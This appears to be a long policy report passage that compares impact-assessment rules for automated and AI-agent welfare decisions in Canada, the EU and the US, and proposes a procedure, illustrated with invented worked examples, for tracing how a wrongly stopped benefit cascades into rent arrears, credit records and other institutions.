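A fee takes a larger share of a poor person's money, and many countries ban fees for welfare applications for that reason. Less obviously, extra paperwork is harder on people who don't have an agent to do it. Suppose an office adds a form that takes two hours by hand or five minutes with an agent. Of 1,000 claimants, 600 use agents, and 2% of them give up, compared with 20% of the other 400. The office loses 92 claims, 80 of them from people without an agent. The 9% drop in applications looks like a success, but most of the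 people the form removed weren't causing the surge.

In-person appointments would stop agents more effectively. They would also exclude people who can't get time off work, can't afford the bus fare or are too ill to travel, unless the office offered home visits or phone calls. South Africa's online-only rule suited people with phones but shut out those who needed help at a counter. Offering both online and in-person routes is safer than offering only one.

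Limits on repeat claims are probably fairer than fees, because they restrict someone who files 50 claims without charging someone who files one. To enforce them, an office has to know who is applying, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services. But people without a phone or the right documents would need another way to prove who they are. An office could also use the records it already holds to offer benefits to people who haven't applied. An outdated record would then lead to a mistaken offer, which is easier to correct than a missed month's food money, as long as the office doesn't later reclaim the benefit as a debt.

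In 21 of the cases, governments used AI tools themselves, mostly for a single step such as detecting fake medical certificates. If offices automate more steps, a claimant's agent may write an application that the office's agent reads, without anyone closely checking either agent's work. Suppose the claimant's agent reads a monthly wage of $800 as a weekly one, and the office's agent finds that the employer reported $800 for the month. A caseworker might guess the mistake and phone the claimant. An agent working under rules like Michigan's could record the discrepancy as a false statement by the claimant, who would then have to explain an answer she never wrote.

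## What current impact assessment rules ask

Officials who assess an AI agent before using it will probably examine little beyond what their assessment form requires. Canada has required many federal departments to complete such a form since 2020. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act creates a similar duty, but that duty won't apply until 2 December 2027. The rules issued to American federal agencies in 2025 don't bind the state offices that run Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment benefits. None of the three sets of rules requires an office to trace how a mistaken decision affects the next institution.

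### A test case

In this invented case, a national benefit office pays a man $600 a month towards his rent. Its AI agent compares the earnings that claimants report with the tax authority's payroll records. His employer has filed one month's wages twice, so he appears to earn double what he reported. The agent writes to him, waits 14 days and stops the payment. He misses the letter and falls behind on his rent, and the arrears end up on his credit record. The office takes four months to correct the mistake. Meanwhile, another agency refuses him help with childcare costs because of the same payroll entry.

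A useful assessment would have made the office consider in advance which institution would react next (here, the landlord), how long a correction would take, what records others would hold, and whether other institutions had already refused the same people.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final results online, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

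The rules behind the questionnaire apply to about 97 institutions. They cover AI, simple rule-based software, pilots that affect real clients, and systems that only advise an officer. The agent in the test case would almost certainly need an assessment.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also lists important exclusions. One is the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's main child benefit. A similar exclusion in the Netherlands and Britain would have exempted the Dutch tax authority and HMRC. Another covers clerical tasks, such as checking that someone has filled in every required field. Software that closed a case over a missing payslip would need an assessment, because closing a case affects the client's interests. But a department might argue that software that only marked the file "incomplete" was doing clerical work,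 even if another rule then closed every incomplete file after 30 days.

The assessment of the test case depends largely on how officials interpret the questions. The wording here comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Question | Answer if officials think only of the payment | Answer if they think of the man's credit record |
|---|---|---|
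| Are the impacts reversible? | Reversible | Difficult to reverse |
| How long could they last? | Brief, or a matter of months | Years |
| How large is the effect on economic interests? | Moderate | High |
| Can clients challenge the decision? | Yes | Yes, but a successful challenge won't change the credit record |

Both sets of answers are defensible. An official who chose the first would not be lying, since the office really can restore the payment.

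One question does mention "downstream impacts". It applies just before launch, and only if the department has compared the system's performance across groups and found differences. The department answers yes or no to whether it has considered and addressed the downstream impacts of those differences. If the agent wrongly stopped 3% of payments in every group, the question would not apply, even if many people lost their homes as a result.

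Other questions partly address the four concerns. Departments have to state whether they will share personal information with other governments or private organisations, whether the system connects to other IT systems, and which clients will suffer the worst effects. They also rate the impact of wrongly including or overlooking someone. A careful official could use the text boxes to explain that a stopped payment leads to rent arrears, but the questionnaire doesn't require this. It also has no question about how long corrections take.

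### How the score changes a department's duties

The risk answers add up to a maximum of 169 points, and the percentage of that maximum determines which of four impact levels applies. This table compares two of the levels, using the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I (up to 25%) | Level III (51–75%) |
|---|---|---|
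| Final decision | The system may decide alone | A human must decide |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert, with published findings |
| Notice to clients | None | Required |
| Explanation | A general one, published online | An individual one for each refusal |
| Approval to operate | None | Head of the department |

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation lowers its risk score by 15%. Suppose the benefit agent scores 95 points, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the risk score drops to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. At that level, the 2023 rules let a system decide without a human. The department could earn many of those points with audit trails, consultations and data checks, which are worth having but would not necessarily get the man's rent money back any sooner.

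The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never studied what happens to people after it stops their benefits can therefore get a lower score than one that has studied this and found serious harm. Requiring departments to choose the highest-scoring option when they don't know would give them a reason to find out.

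Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. If the answers on reversibility, duration and economic interests each score one to four points, changing all three from the mildest to the most severe would add nine points, about 5% of the maximum score. That would raise a system's level only if its score was already close to the boundary.

Clients can challenge a decision about their own case, but the directive gives them no way to contest the assessment itself. Departments that break the rules face whatever measures the Treasury Board considers appropriate.

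### An assessment of unemployment benefits

A published assessment shows how officials have answered these questions. It covers a model that Canada's employment department trained to sort requests to recalculate unemployment benefits. The department gets about 300,000 of these requests a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, and officers can concentrate on the rest.

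Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put the system at Level I. Officials rated its effects as reversible and "most likely to be brief". They also said the clients were not particularly vulnerable, although the programme serves people who have lost their jobs. They justified several of these ratings with a paragraph about reducing the backlog, which they used to answer six questions and which does not address how long a mistake would last.

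The assessment identifies the worst case, in which someone owed a higher benefit has their recalculation closed. It reports that the model identifies cases with no change correctly 90% of the time. If that means nine in ten closures are right, then 10,000 of every 100,000 would be wrong. Some of these mistakes would spare people from having to repay money they had been overpaid, and others would leave people underpaid. Officers recalculate the benefit if a client gets in touch, and they check some closed cases at random. But the model deals with claims that have ended or gone dormant, so many of these people have little reason to get in touch, and an underpayment that nobody notices is never corrected.

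The system may still be a good idea, because without it people owed money would wait in a long queue behind cases that make no difference to anyone. The weakness is in the assessment. Of its 30 risk points, 18 came from questions about data and only nine from questions about impact, because officials chose the mildest answers on reversibility, duration and every kind of effect on people.

This is one assessment on an older version of the questionnaire, so it may not be typical. The Treasury Board team in charge calls the process a work in progress and has repeatedly revised the questions and scoring, according to a World Privacy Forum review (2024). The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments log complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule the system. Such a log could reveal downstream harm after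 launch, as long as people know whom to tell. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also recommended that a senior official sign a report confirming compliance.

### Waiting for a Canadian visa

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares another Canadian assessment with Reddit discussions among visa applicants. The assessment covers an algorithm that the immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications by risk, which affects how quickly staff process them. The researchers also read an expert review of the system by the National Research Council of Canada.

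They found three mismatches. The official documents describe the system as transparent, but applicants pieced together its logic by comparing their cases with other people's. The documents also describe one uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended on where they came from. Finally, waiting was itself a serious burden for applicants, and the assessment did not adequately capture this.

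The questionnaire's wording may help explain the last finding. Departments estimate how long the impacts "from the decision" could last, but a person who is still waiting has no decision yet. An agent that approves simple cases and leaves the others in a queue could do most of its harm while people wait. If someone loses a job offer in the fourth month of waiting and gets the visa in the fifth, the department will record an approval.

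Reddit users are not a random sample of applicants, and people who were approved quickly have less reason to post. Those who do post can't tell how much of a delay the algorithm caused. The department also uses a separate tool, Chinook, which condenses files so that officers can decide faster, and applicants may not know which of the two affected them. The study is good evidence that the assessment leaves out something applicants care about, but it doesn't measure how much harm the algorithm did.

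### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk AI systems. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. In the test case, the benefit office and a bank that used AI to judge the man's loan application would each have to carry out an assessment, but neither would have to share its assessment with the other.

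The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) points out that this entry covers public authorities and those acting for them. A charity that uses the same software to distribute its own aid would not clearly be covered.

The Act also applies only to AI, which leaves out software that just follows rules people wrote. Robodebt's simple division would probably not have needed an assessment, and Michigan's MiDAS might not have either. Canada's rules cover more kinds of software, but they exclude software that only automates calculations. Under Canada's rules, an Australian official could have tried to argue that Robodebt's income averaging was just a calculation.

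As adopted in 2024, Article 27 requires the organisation to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The second item could easily include the man's rent arrears and credit record, since the Act does not limit harm to what happens inside the office. But an office could also write only "wrongful loss of benefit". The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire for organisations to fill in. A line in the final version about effects at other institutions would make more difference than anything in the Act's article.

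Article 27 has no scores or levels, so a frank description of severe harm doesn't trigger extra duties as it might in Canada. The office sends its results to the national regulator and must update them if the facts change. A public authority must also enter a summary in an EU database. Article 27 doesn't require the office to consult the people affected, but they can complain to the regulator under another part of the Act, or ask for an explanation of a decision about them.

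### What the new date means

These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk uses, which include benefits, hiring and credit.

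The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This includes Article 27, the last article of section 3, so a benefit office that starts using an agent today does not yet have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Other parts of the Act already apply, and all of it will take effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

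Some offices may be able to wait longer. The 2024 text exempted systems already in use when the high-risk rules began, unless their design later changed significantly. Public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If that exemption moves with the new start date, an office that deploys an agent in November 2027 could put off its assessment for more than two and a half years. That would give offices an incentive to deploy agents before assessing them.

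The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap. It requires an impact assessment when an organisation systematically uses automated processing to evaluate people and make decisions with legal effects, as it would with the benefit agent. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR in force.

The GDPR also addresses one of the four concerns more directly than Article 27 does. An organisation that corrects someone's data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the benefit office had told a debt collector that the man owed money, it would have to tell the collector about the correction. The duty wouldn't apply to the credit bureau, because the bureau's information came from the landlord and was accurate.

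### American rules for high-impact AI

The White House budget office set the American rules in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. AI used to decide whether people keep an important federal benefit is high-impact by default. Agencies had a year to adopt a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it.

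An agency has to test the AI and complete an impact assessment before deployment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system reviews it, and an official formally accepts the risk. The agency must then monitor the system for harmful effects, seek feedback from the public, and offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

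Under the American memorandum, unlike in Canada, severe effects don't move a system to a higher tier. The main choice is whether the system counts as high-impact, which tempts agencies to avoid that label by describing an agent's output as one factor among several. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish the assessments, so outsiders might never see an American equivalent of Canada's unemployment assessment, whose weak reasoning is public.

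The larger limitation is that the memorandum covers federal agencies but not states. The Social Security Administration would have to follow these rules if it used an agent to stop someone's Supplemental Security Income, but Nebraska would not if it used the same agent to stop someone's Medicaid, even though the federal government pays much of Medicaid's cost.

The federal health department's plan for state and local benefit offices (HHS, 2024) treats ending someone's benefits as a use of AI that affects their rights, whether the system decides or only recommends. It lists high rates of procedural terminations and mistaken automatic terminations as risks. It also comes closer to addressing downstream harm than anything in Article 27, because it warns that an AI system that improves efficiency in one area could harm services elsewhere, with health care as an example.

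But the plan's recommendations were never mandatory, and it rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and a budget office memorandum that M-25-21 replaced. Anyone applying its risk categories to cascading harms would also need to be careful. It lists software that transcribes uploaded documents among the uses unlikely to affect anyone's rights, but a misread payslip can be the first error in a long chain. HHS adds that the actual risk depends on the context.

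State offices can also use the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026), a voluntary, practical guide to oversight, security and accountability for systems that act with less human direction.

### The four concerns compared

The table shows what each instrument would require of the office in the test case.

| Concern | Canada | EU Article 27 | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next institution affected | Not required, beyond naming the kinds of organisation that receive data | Only if the office counts the landlord's reaction as a specific risk | Not required |
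| Time to correction | A rough duration for the impacts, but no correction time | A description of complaint handling, but no time | Timely review, but no estimate |
| Records held by others | Whether the office shares data | Not mentioned, though the GDPR covers data the office disclosed | Not mentioned |
| People already refused elsewhere | Only if the office names them as a badly affected group | Only if the office names them as a category of people | Not mentioned |

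An office could meet the requirements of all three instruments without learning that its agent and the childcare agency's software had relied on the same faulty payroll entry.

### The case for narrow assessments

The best argument for assessing only the first decision is that an office can do it. The office has its own case files and can count how many stopped payments it later restored. It has no access to landlords' records, and privacy law may rightly prevent it from getting them. It also can't control whether a landlord reports arrears after one missed payment or after three.

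Forecasts would often be guesses anyway. Officials predicting how a bad credit record affects employment would reach very different answers depending on whether they used the Swedish or American studies. They could enter a number if a form required one, but it might mean very little.

Standard questions also make systems easier to compare. Anyone can see that one Canadian system is at Level I and another at Level III, and ask why. Open-ended descriptions of social harm would vary with the imagination and honesty of their writers. The unemployment assessment shows that scores vary for the same reasons, but its weak reasoning is easy to find because everyone answers the same questions.

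Narrow questions are easier to enforce, too. The Canadian questionnaire includes one on whether a project needs new legal authority, with a space for the reason. If Australia had required a published answer to that question, lawyers and journalists could have challenged, years earlier, the claim that Robodebt needed no change in the law. A general duty to "consider effects on society" would have been much easier to satisfy with a few vague sentences. Enforcement of Article 27 is weaker than it looks, because the 2024 text's fines for breaking users' other duties do not cover it, and penalties depend on each country's law.

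Longer assessments can also delay systems that help people. The child protection score in Colorado seems to have reduced injuries, and a county that had to trace every possible consequence first might never have tried it. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment allowed more time without fixing this. If she is right, adding questions about landlords and lenders would make the problem worse. Some offices might respond by choosing cruder software that falls outside the rules, but simple calculations can also do serious damage, as Robodebt did.

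These are good reasons not to demand a full forecast, but they don't apply equally to all four concerns. Identifying people whom other institutions have already refused requires those institutions' data, so a single office could reasonably leave it out. The office needs no data to name the landlord as the next to react to a stopped rent payment. It also knows who it sends information to. And it can calculate the time to correction from dates in its own files, which is as feasible, comparable and enforceable as an error rate. A narrow assessment could include these last three concerns without becoming a fuller procedure for following harm across institutions.

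## A procedure for following harm across institutions

The closest existing procedure comes from environmental law, where it is called cumulative effects assessment. Since the 1970s, American officials have had to consider how a new road or power plant would add to the damage from everything else nearby, and Canada later adopted a similar rule. Much of the method would suit a benefit office that uses an AI agent, but environmental officials have rarely applied it well.

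### Cumulative effects assessment

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their plans. Regulations from 1978 required them to include the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, no matter who takes them. *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, explains how to do this. It notes that decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

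The handbook sets out 11 steps. An analyst starts by picking the effects that matter, setting the area and period to study, and looking for other actions that affect the same river, species or community. The analyst then works out how much stress it is already under and how much more it can take. The last steps are to trace causes and effects, judge how large the effects are, change the plan to reduce the harm, and monitor what happens. The options must always include doing nothing, as a baseline.

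The most useful idea for a benefit office is to start from whatever might come to harm, rather than from the project. Duinker and Greig (2006) explain why in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, using the example of a stream whose fish are safe as long as people take no more than 70% of the water. One project takes 40% and another 35%. Neither would have a detectable effect alone, but together they take 75% and devastate the fish.

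Suppose a family can lose $150 a month and still pay its rent. The tax authority deducts $90 for an old debt, and the benefit office deducts $80 for an overpayment. Each office could show that its own deduction is affordable, but together they leave the family $20 short of its rent.

The hardest part is deciding where to stop, because boundaries that are too wide make the analysis unmanageable and ones that are too narrow leave out important effects. The Council advises continuing until the effects are no longer significant or no longer interest the people affected, which leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement.

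### Why it has worked badly

The handbook cites a review of 89 short environmental assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

Canada made cumulative effects assessment compulsory in 1995. A decade later, Duinker and Greig, who had worked on such assessments for about 20 years, wrote that current practice was "doing more damage than good". They mainly blame incentives. A developer wants approval at the lowest cost and has little reason to study other companies' projects, whose plans may be confidential. The usual result is an ordinary assessment with a token chapter on cumulative effects at the end. The public may then assume that someone is managing those effects.

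They base their verdict on their own careers rather than a formal review of cases, but others agree. In *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016) found that understanding of the subject was weak and progress slow after 25 years of effort. Duinker is an author of both works, so this isn't a fully independent opinion. In a literature review, *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, Blakley concluded that the concept was still not well understood in 2018.

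Duinker and Greig want governments to assess whole regions so that each developer can start from the results. The equivalent for benefits would be a national study, available to every office, of what happens to people after a payment stops. The Dutch figures on people in arrears with several public bodies are a small start.

In the United States, the legal duty to consider such effects has mostly gone. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the agency approving an oil railway in Utah did not have to consider separate projects upstream and downstream of it, namely wells and refineries, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that agencies used to ask whether an effect was reasonably foreseeable, and that the Court now lets them ask instead whether they regulate the activity that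 causes it. Agencies may still consider effects beyond that, but courts can't require them to.

The Council also withdrew its regulations, through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*. The Interior Department dropped its own requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

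### Proposals from research on algorithms

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" to describe how effects build up when AI components from different organisations interact. In one of their examples, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, which leads to a formal report. Typically nobody involved can see the whole chain, so Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace data through each hand-off and work out who should repair the damage. Their chains link pieces of software, but a benefit office also has to consider people outside the software, such as landlords.

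Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that institutions should judge a predictive tool by what happens to people, not by how accurate its predictions are. They borrow a diagram from programme evaluation that connects an organisation's staff and data to its activities, and those activities to short-term and long-term outcomes. They also ask what the institution would do without the tool, since the alternative is usually manual rules and human judgement, which have faults too.

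*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "human impact statement", based partly on California's environmental law. An organisation would study whether a system harms particular groups, explain why it chose one design over the alternatives, and keep testing the system after launch. The commitment would be substantive, so a thorough report alone would not satisfy it.

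Anyone who measures impacts also has to remember that they are only proxies for harms. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) quotes earlier research by Metcalf and colleagues that makes this point. A count of missed rent payments, for instance, leaves out a family that paid the rent by eating less.

### Seven steps

None of these proposals follows a mistaken decision from one social institution to the next. The seven steps in this table combine their ideas with lessons from the benefit scandals. Nobody has tested this combination.

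| Step | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| List each action the agent can take | The diagrams that Liu, Raji and colleagues use |
| Name who receives the result | Neumann and Singh, extended to people who never receive any data |
| Estimate each link | The cause-and-effect steps of the Council on Environmental Quality |
| Set a stopping rule | The same handbook, with a stricter test |
| Record time to correction | The Michigan fraud cases |
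| Sample affected people later | Monitoring in environmental assessment, and the testing after launch in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* |
| Assign someone to reverse the effects elsewhere | Neumann and Singh ask who should do this, and naming one official is an addition |

Suppose a benefit office plans to use an agent that compares claimants' reported earnings with payroll records. The office should start by listing everything the agent has permission to do, even if it intends the agent only to write to claimants. The agent's account in the case system might also let it stop payments and send debts to a collector. The list should include anything that happens automatically when nobody replies, such as a closure after 30 days.

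The office then lists everyone who will receive each result or be affected by it. A diagram of data flows would include a debt collector who gets a file from the office, but it would leave out a landlord who reacts only to the missing rent. Shelby and colleagues sort harms into five types that could serve as a checklist: unfair shares of resources, demeaning portrayals, worse service for some groups, harm between people, and damage to society. They also warn that such lists draw attention to some problems at the expense of others.

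For each link, the office needs low, middle and high estimates, and a note of the evidence behind them. Suppose 1,000 people wrongly lose a benefit. The best guesses are that 40% of them miss a rent payment, 10% of those are evicted, and 20% of those evicted lose their jobs. The true rate at each link could be half or double the guess.

| Result | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Missed rent | 400 | 200–800 |
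| Eviction | 40 | 10–160 |
| Lost job | 8 | 1–64 |

After three links, the high estimate is 64 times the low one. A sensible rule is to stop estimating when another link could not change what the office would do. If the missed rent alone justifies hiring more staff to correct mistakes, an uncertain figure for lost jobs adds little. Severe harms are an exception. Forty evictions may matter more than 400 late payments, so the office should keep looking for evictions even if it can't predict how many there will be.

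Once the agent is running, the office records how long each correction takes, including cases still open. Some months later, staff contact a random sample of the people affected. If they reach 300 people and 40% have missed rent, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. They should ask the same questions of similar people whose payments never stopped. People who have lost their homes are the hardest to reach, so the survey will probably understate the worst harm.

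Finally, the office assigns one named official to undo the effects at other institutions. This official calls off the debt collector, notifies any agency that relied on the decision, and gives the claimant a letter for the landlord. The office could also pay late fees, which would cost $20,000 for 400 fees of $50 each.

### Two systems with 100,000 cases each

In this invented example, an office has to choose between two systems, and each would handle 100,000 cases a year.

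| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits wrongly stopped | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Time to correction | 14 days | 120 days |
| Share of those affected who miss rent | 5% | 40% |
| People who miss rent | 100 | 400 |

Four times as many people miss their rent under System B, even though it makes half as many mistakes and would score better on an ordinary accuracy test.

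Since System A makes twice as many mistakes, System B does more harm only if the people it wrongly cuts off are more than twice as likely to miss rent as those System A wrongly cuts off. The rate of missed rent for System A is 5%, so System A becomes the more harmful system if the rate for System B falls below 10%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Miss rent under A | Miss rent under B |
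|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 |
| System B's mistakes take 29 days to correct | 100 | 100 |
| System A's claimants have no savings, and 20% miss rent | 400 | 400 |
| 400 of System A's 2,000 never complain and stay cut off, and 80% of them miss rent | 400 | 400 |
| Leave out people who would have missed rent anyway | 40 | 250 |

The 29-day figure assumes that the share of people missing rent rises steadily with the delay, from 5% after 14 days to 40% after 120. The last row assumes that 3% of System A's group would have missed rent within 14 days anyway, and 15% of System B's group within 120 days. This lowers both totals, but System B still does worse.

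The row about people who never complain deserves the most attention. As in Michigan, an average based only on corrected cases would leave these people out. If a fifth of the people System A wrongly cut off never got their money back, its advantage would disappear.

The ranking also depends on what the office counts as harm. Losing a benefit is unpleasant even for people who manage to pay the rent. System A wrongly stops benefits for 1,000 more people, while System B causes 300 more missed rent payments. If a wrongful stop is more than 30% as bad as a missed payment, System A does more harm overall. This calculation favors System B because it treats a 14-day stop and a 120-day stop as equally bad, apart from any missed rent.

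The office doesn't need precise figures to use this procedure. Suppose it thinks the rate for System B is between 15% and 50%. System B causes more missed rent at every rate in that range, so better data wouldn't change the choice. The office should also ask why System B's corrections take 120 days. With 14-day corrections, System B would cause about 50 people to miss rent, fewer than either system causes now.

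### Objections to tracing

One objection is that nobody can separate the causes. People on benefits miss rent for many reasons, and Dutch statisticians gave up studying the children in the benefits scandal partly because they had no good comparison. Institutions also tend to introduce new tools alongside other changes. Pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since courts there adopted algorithmic risk scores, but Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to distinguish from those of wider criminal justice reforms.

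This objection is strong against claims about individuals but weaker against claims about groups. In the example above, System B's mistakes caused about 250 of the 400 missed payments, but nobody can say which 250. An office choosing between two systems doesn't need to know that, although a court awarding compensation might. The estimate depends on finding similar people whose payments continued, so the office has to plan the comparison before launch.

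Linking people's benefit, rent and credit records would itself be a form of surveillance. The Dutch tax authority's list of fraud suspicions shows how a file can hurt the people in it, and a record that someone fell behind on rent could easily become a risk score. But most of the seven steps use only the office's own files, and the follow-up can rely on a few hundred people who agree to answer questions rather than linked records for all 100,000. If linked records are essential, an independent researcher could hold them and publish only totals, as suggested for the Workday case. The people with the most reason to distrust the office may refuse to take part in the follow-up, so some harms will go unmeasured, but that is probably better than linking everyone's records.

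Long chains also invite speculation. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement in the railway case that a modest project should not become "a scapegoat for everything that ensues". A stopping rule and honest ranges partly address this problem. The railway's regulator had no power over oil wells. A benefit office doesn't control landlords either, but it does control how long its own mistakes last, which largely determines how many people miss rent. Three justices would have decided the railway case on narrower grounds. In Paterson's account, they thought an agency must consider effects only when it could act on the information. Missed rent would meet that test because the office could respond by correcting its mistakes sooner.

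The hardest objection to answer is that an assessment can make a system look respectable when the office should have refused it. In Canada, token chapters on cumulative effects did something similar for projects affecting rivers. Adding seven steps to a form could do the same for an AI agent, especially if the office that wants the agent also fills in the form.

*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues, based on environmental assessment, that who has to answer to whom matters more than what the report must contain. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that impact assessments work only as well as the incentives around them.

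An office could reduce this risk by committing in advance to a limit, such as switching the agent off if more than 100 people a year miss rent because of it. The assessment should compare outcomes with and without the agent, and someone outside the office should have the power to block its use. If nobody has that power, tracing the harm may just produce a more detailed justification for a decision the office has already made.

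### Fairness statistics as the wrong object

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. On this view, fairness is a property of the whole system that makes the decisions, including the staff, the rules and the routes of appeal, so asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error.

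Narayanan's best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Narayanan asks readers to imagine there was no such gap. Jailing people for crimes they might commit could still be unjust, and comparing groups would not lead anyone to ask whether it was.

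Another of his examples is hiring. Journalists found that one video-interview tool scored a candidate much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers mostly use such tools to hire for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire software engineers. Even if each tool treated every group equally, poorer people would still be the ones who have to perform for a machine. Assessors can't detect this disparity if their definition of fairness covers only one system at a time.

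Institutions can also turn the same scores into different outcomes. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for black and white defendants, so the gap came from differences between counties, which a test of the scores would not have predicted.

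Narayanan accepts that pressure over unequal treatment has led to real improvements, such as Amazon scrapping a résumé screener that was biased against women, so fairness statistics can still serve as a warning. He also wants more measurement of the whole system. He cites a survey by Stevenson and Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can pick out people dangerous enough to justify it. An office could use a similar survey to compare the harm of a wrongful stop with that of a missed rent payment.

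### Appeals and payment pending review

Narayanan is more concerned about explanations and appeals, which protect people when a system makes a decision about them, than about audits and impact assessments, which mostly happen while developers are designing the system. He thinks the lack of explanations and appeals is the root cause of many welfare fraud scandals. These protections are harder to win than statistical fixes because they require staff, and institutions often automate to save on staff.

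An appeal is much less useful if payments stop while it is under way. An office could keep paying anyone who disputes a decision until a person has reviewed it. This policy, like the pause in debt recovery that the Robodebt commission recommended, doesn't require the office to predict later harm, but it helps only people who object.

Suppose System B's office adopts this rule, and 600 of the 1,000 people it would wrongly cut off object before their payments stop. None of those 600 misses rent because of the mistake. Of the other 400, 40% do, so the number of people who miss rent because of the mistake falls from 400 to 160. Another 800 people who are ineligible object and get $500 a month during the review, which costs $1.6 million if reviews take four months and $400,000 if they take one.

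Such a rule shifts the burden of a slow review from the claimant to the office, which gives the office a reason to hurry. If an office has the resources for either this rule or a full tracing exercise, but not both, it should probably choose the rule.

But none of the 160 people who still miss rent responded, perhaps because they never saw the letter, so the office would have to search for them to find them. It would also have to decide what happens to people who lose their appeals. If it reclaims everything it paid during a four-month review, each of them will owe $2,000, and some people may not object because they fear that debt.
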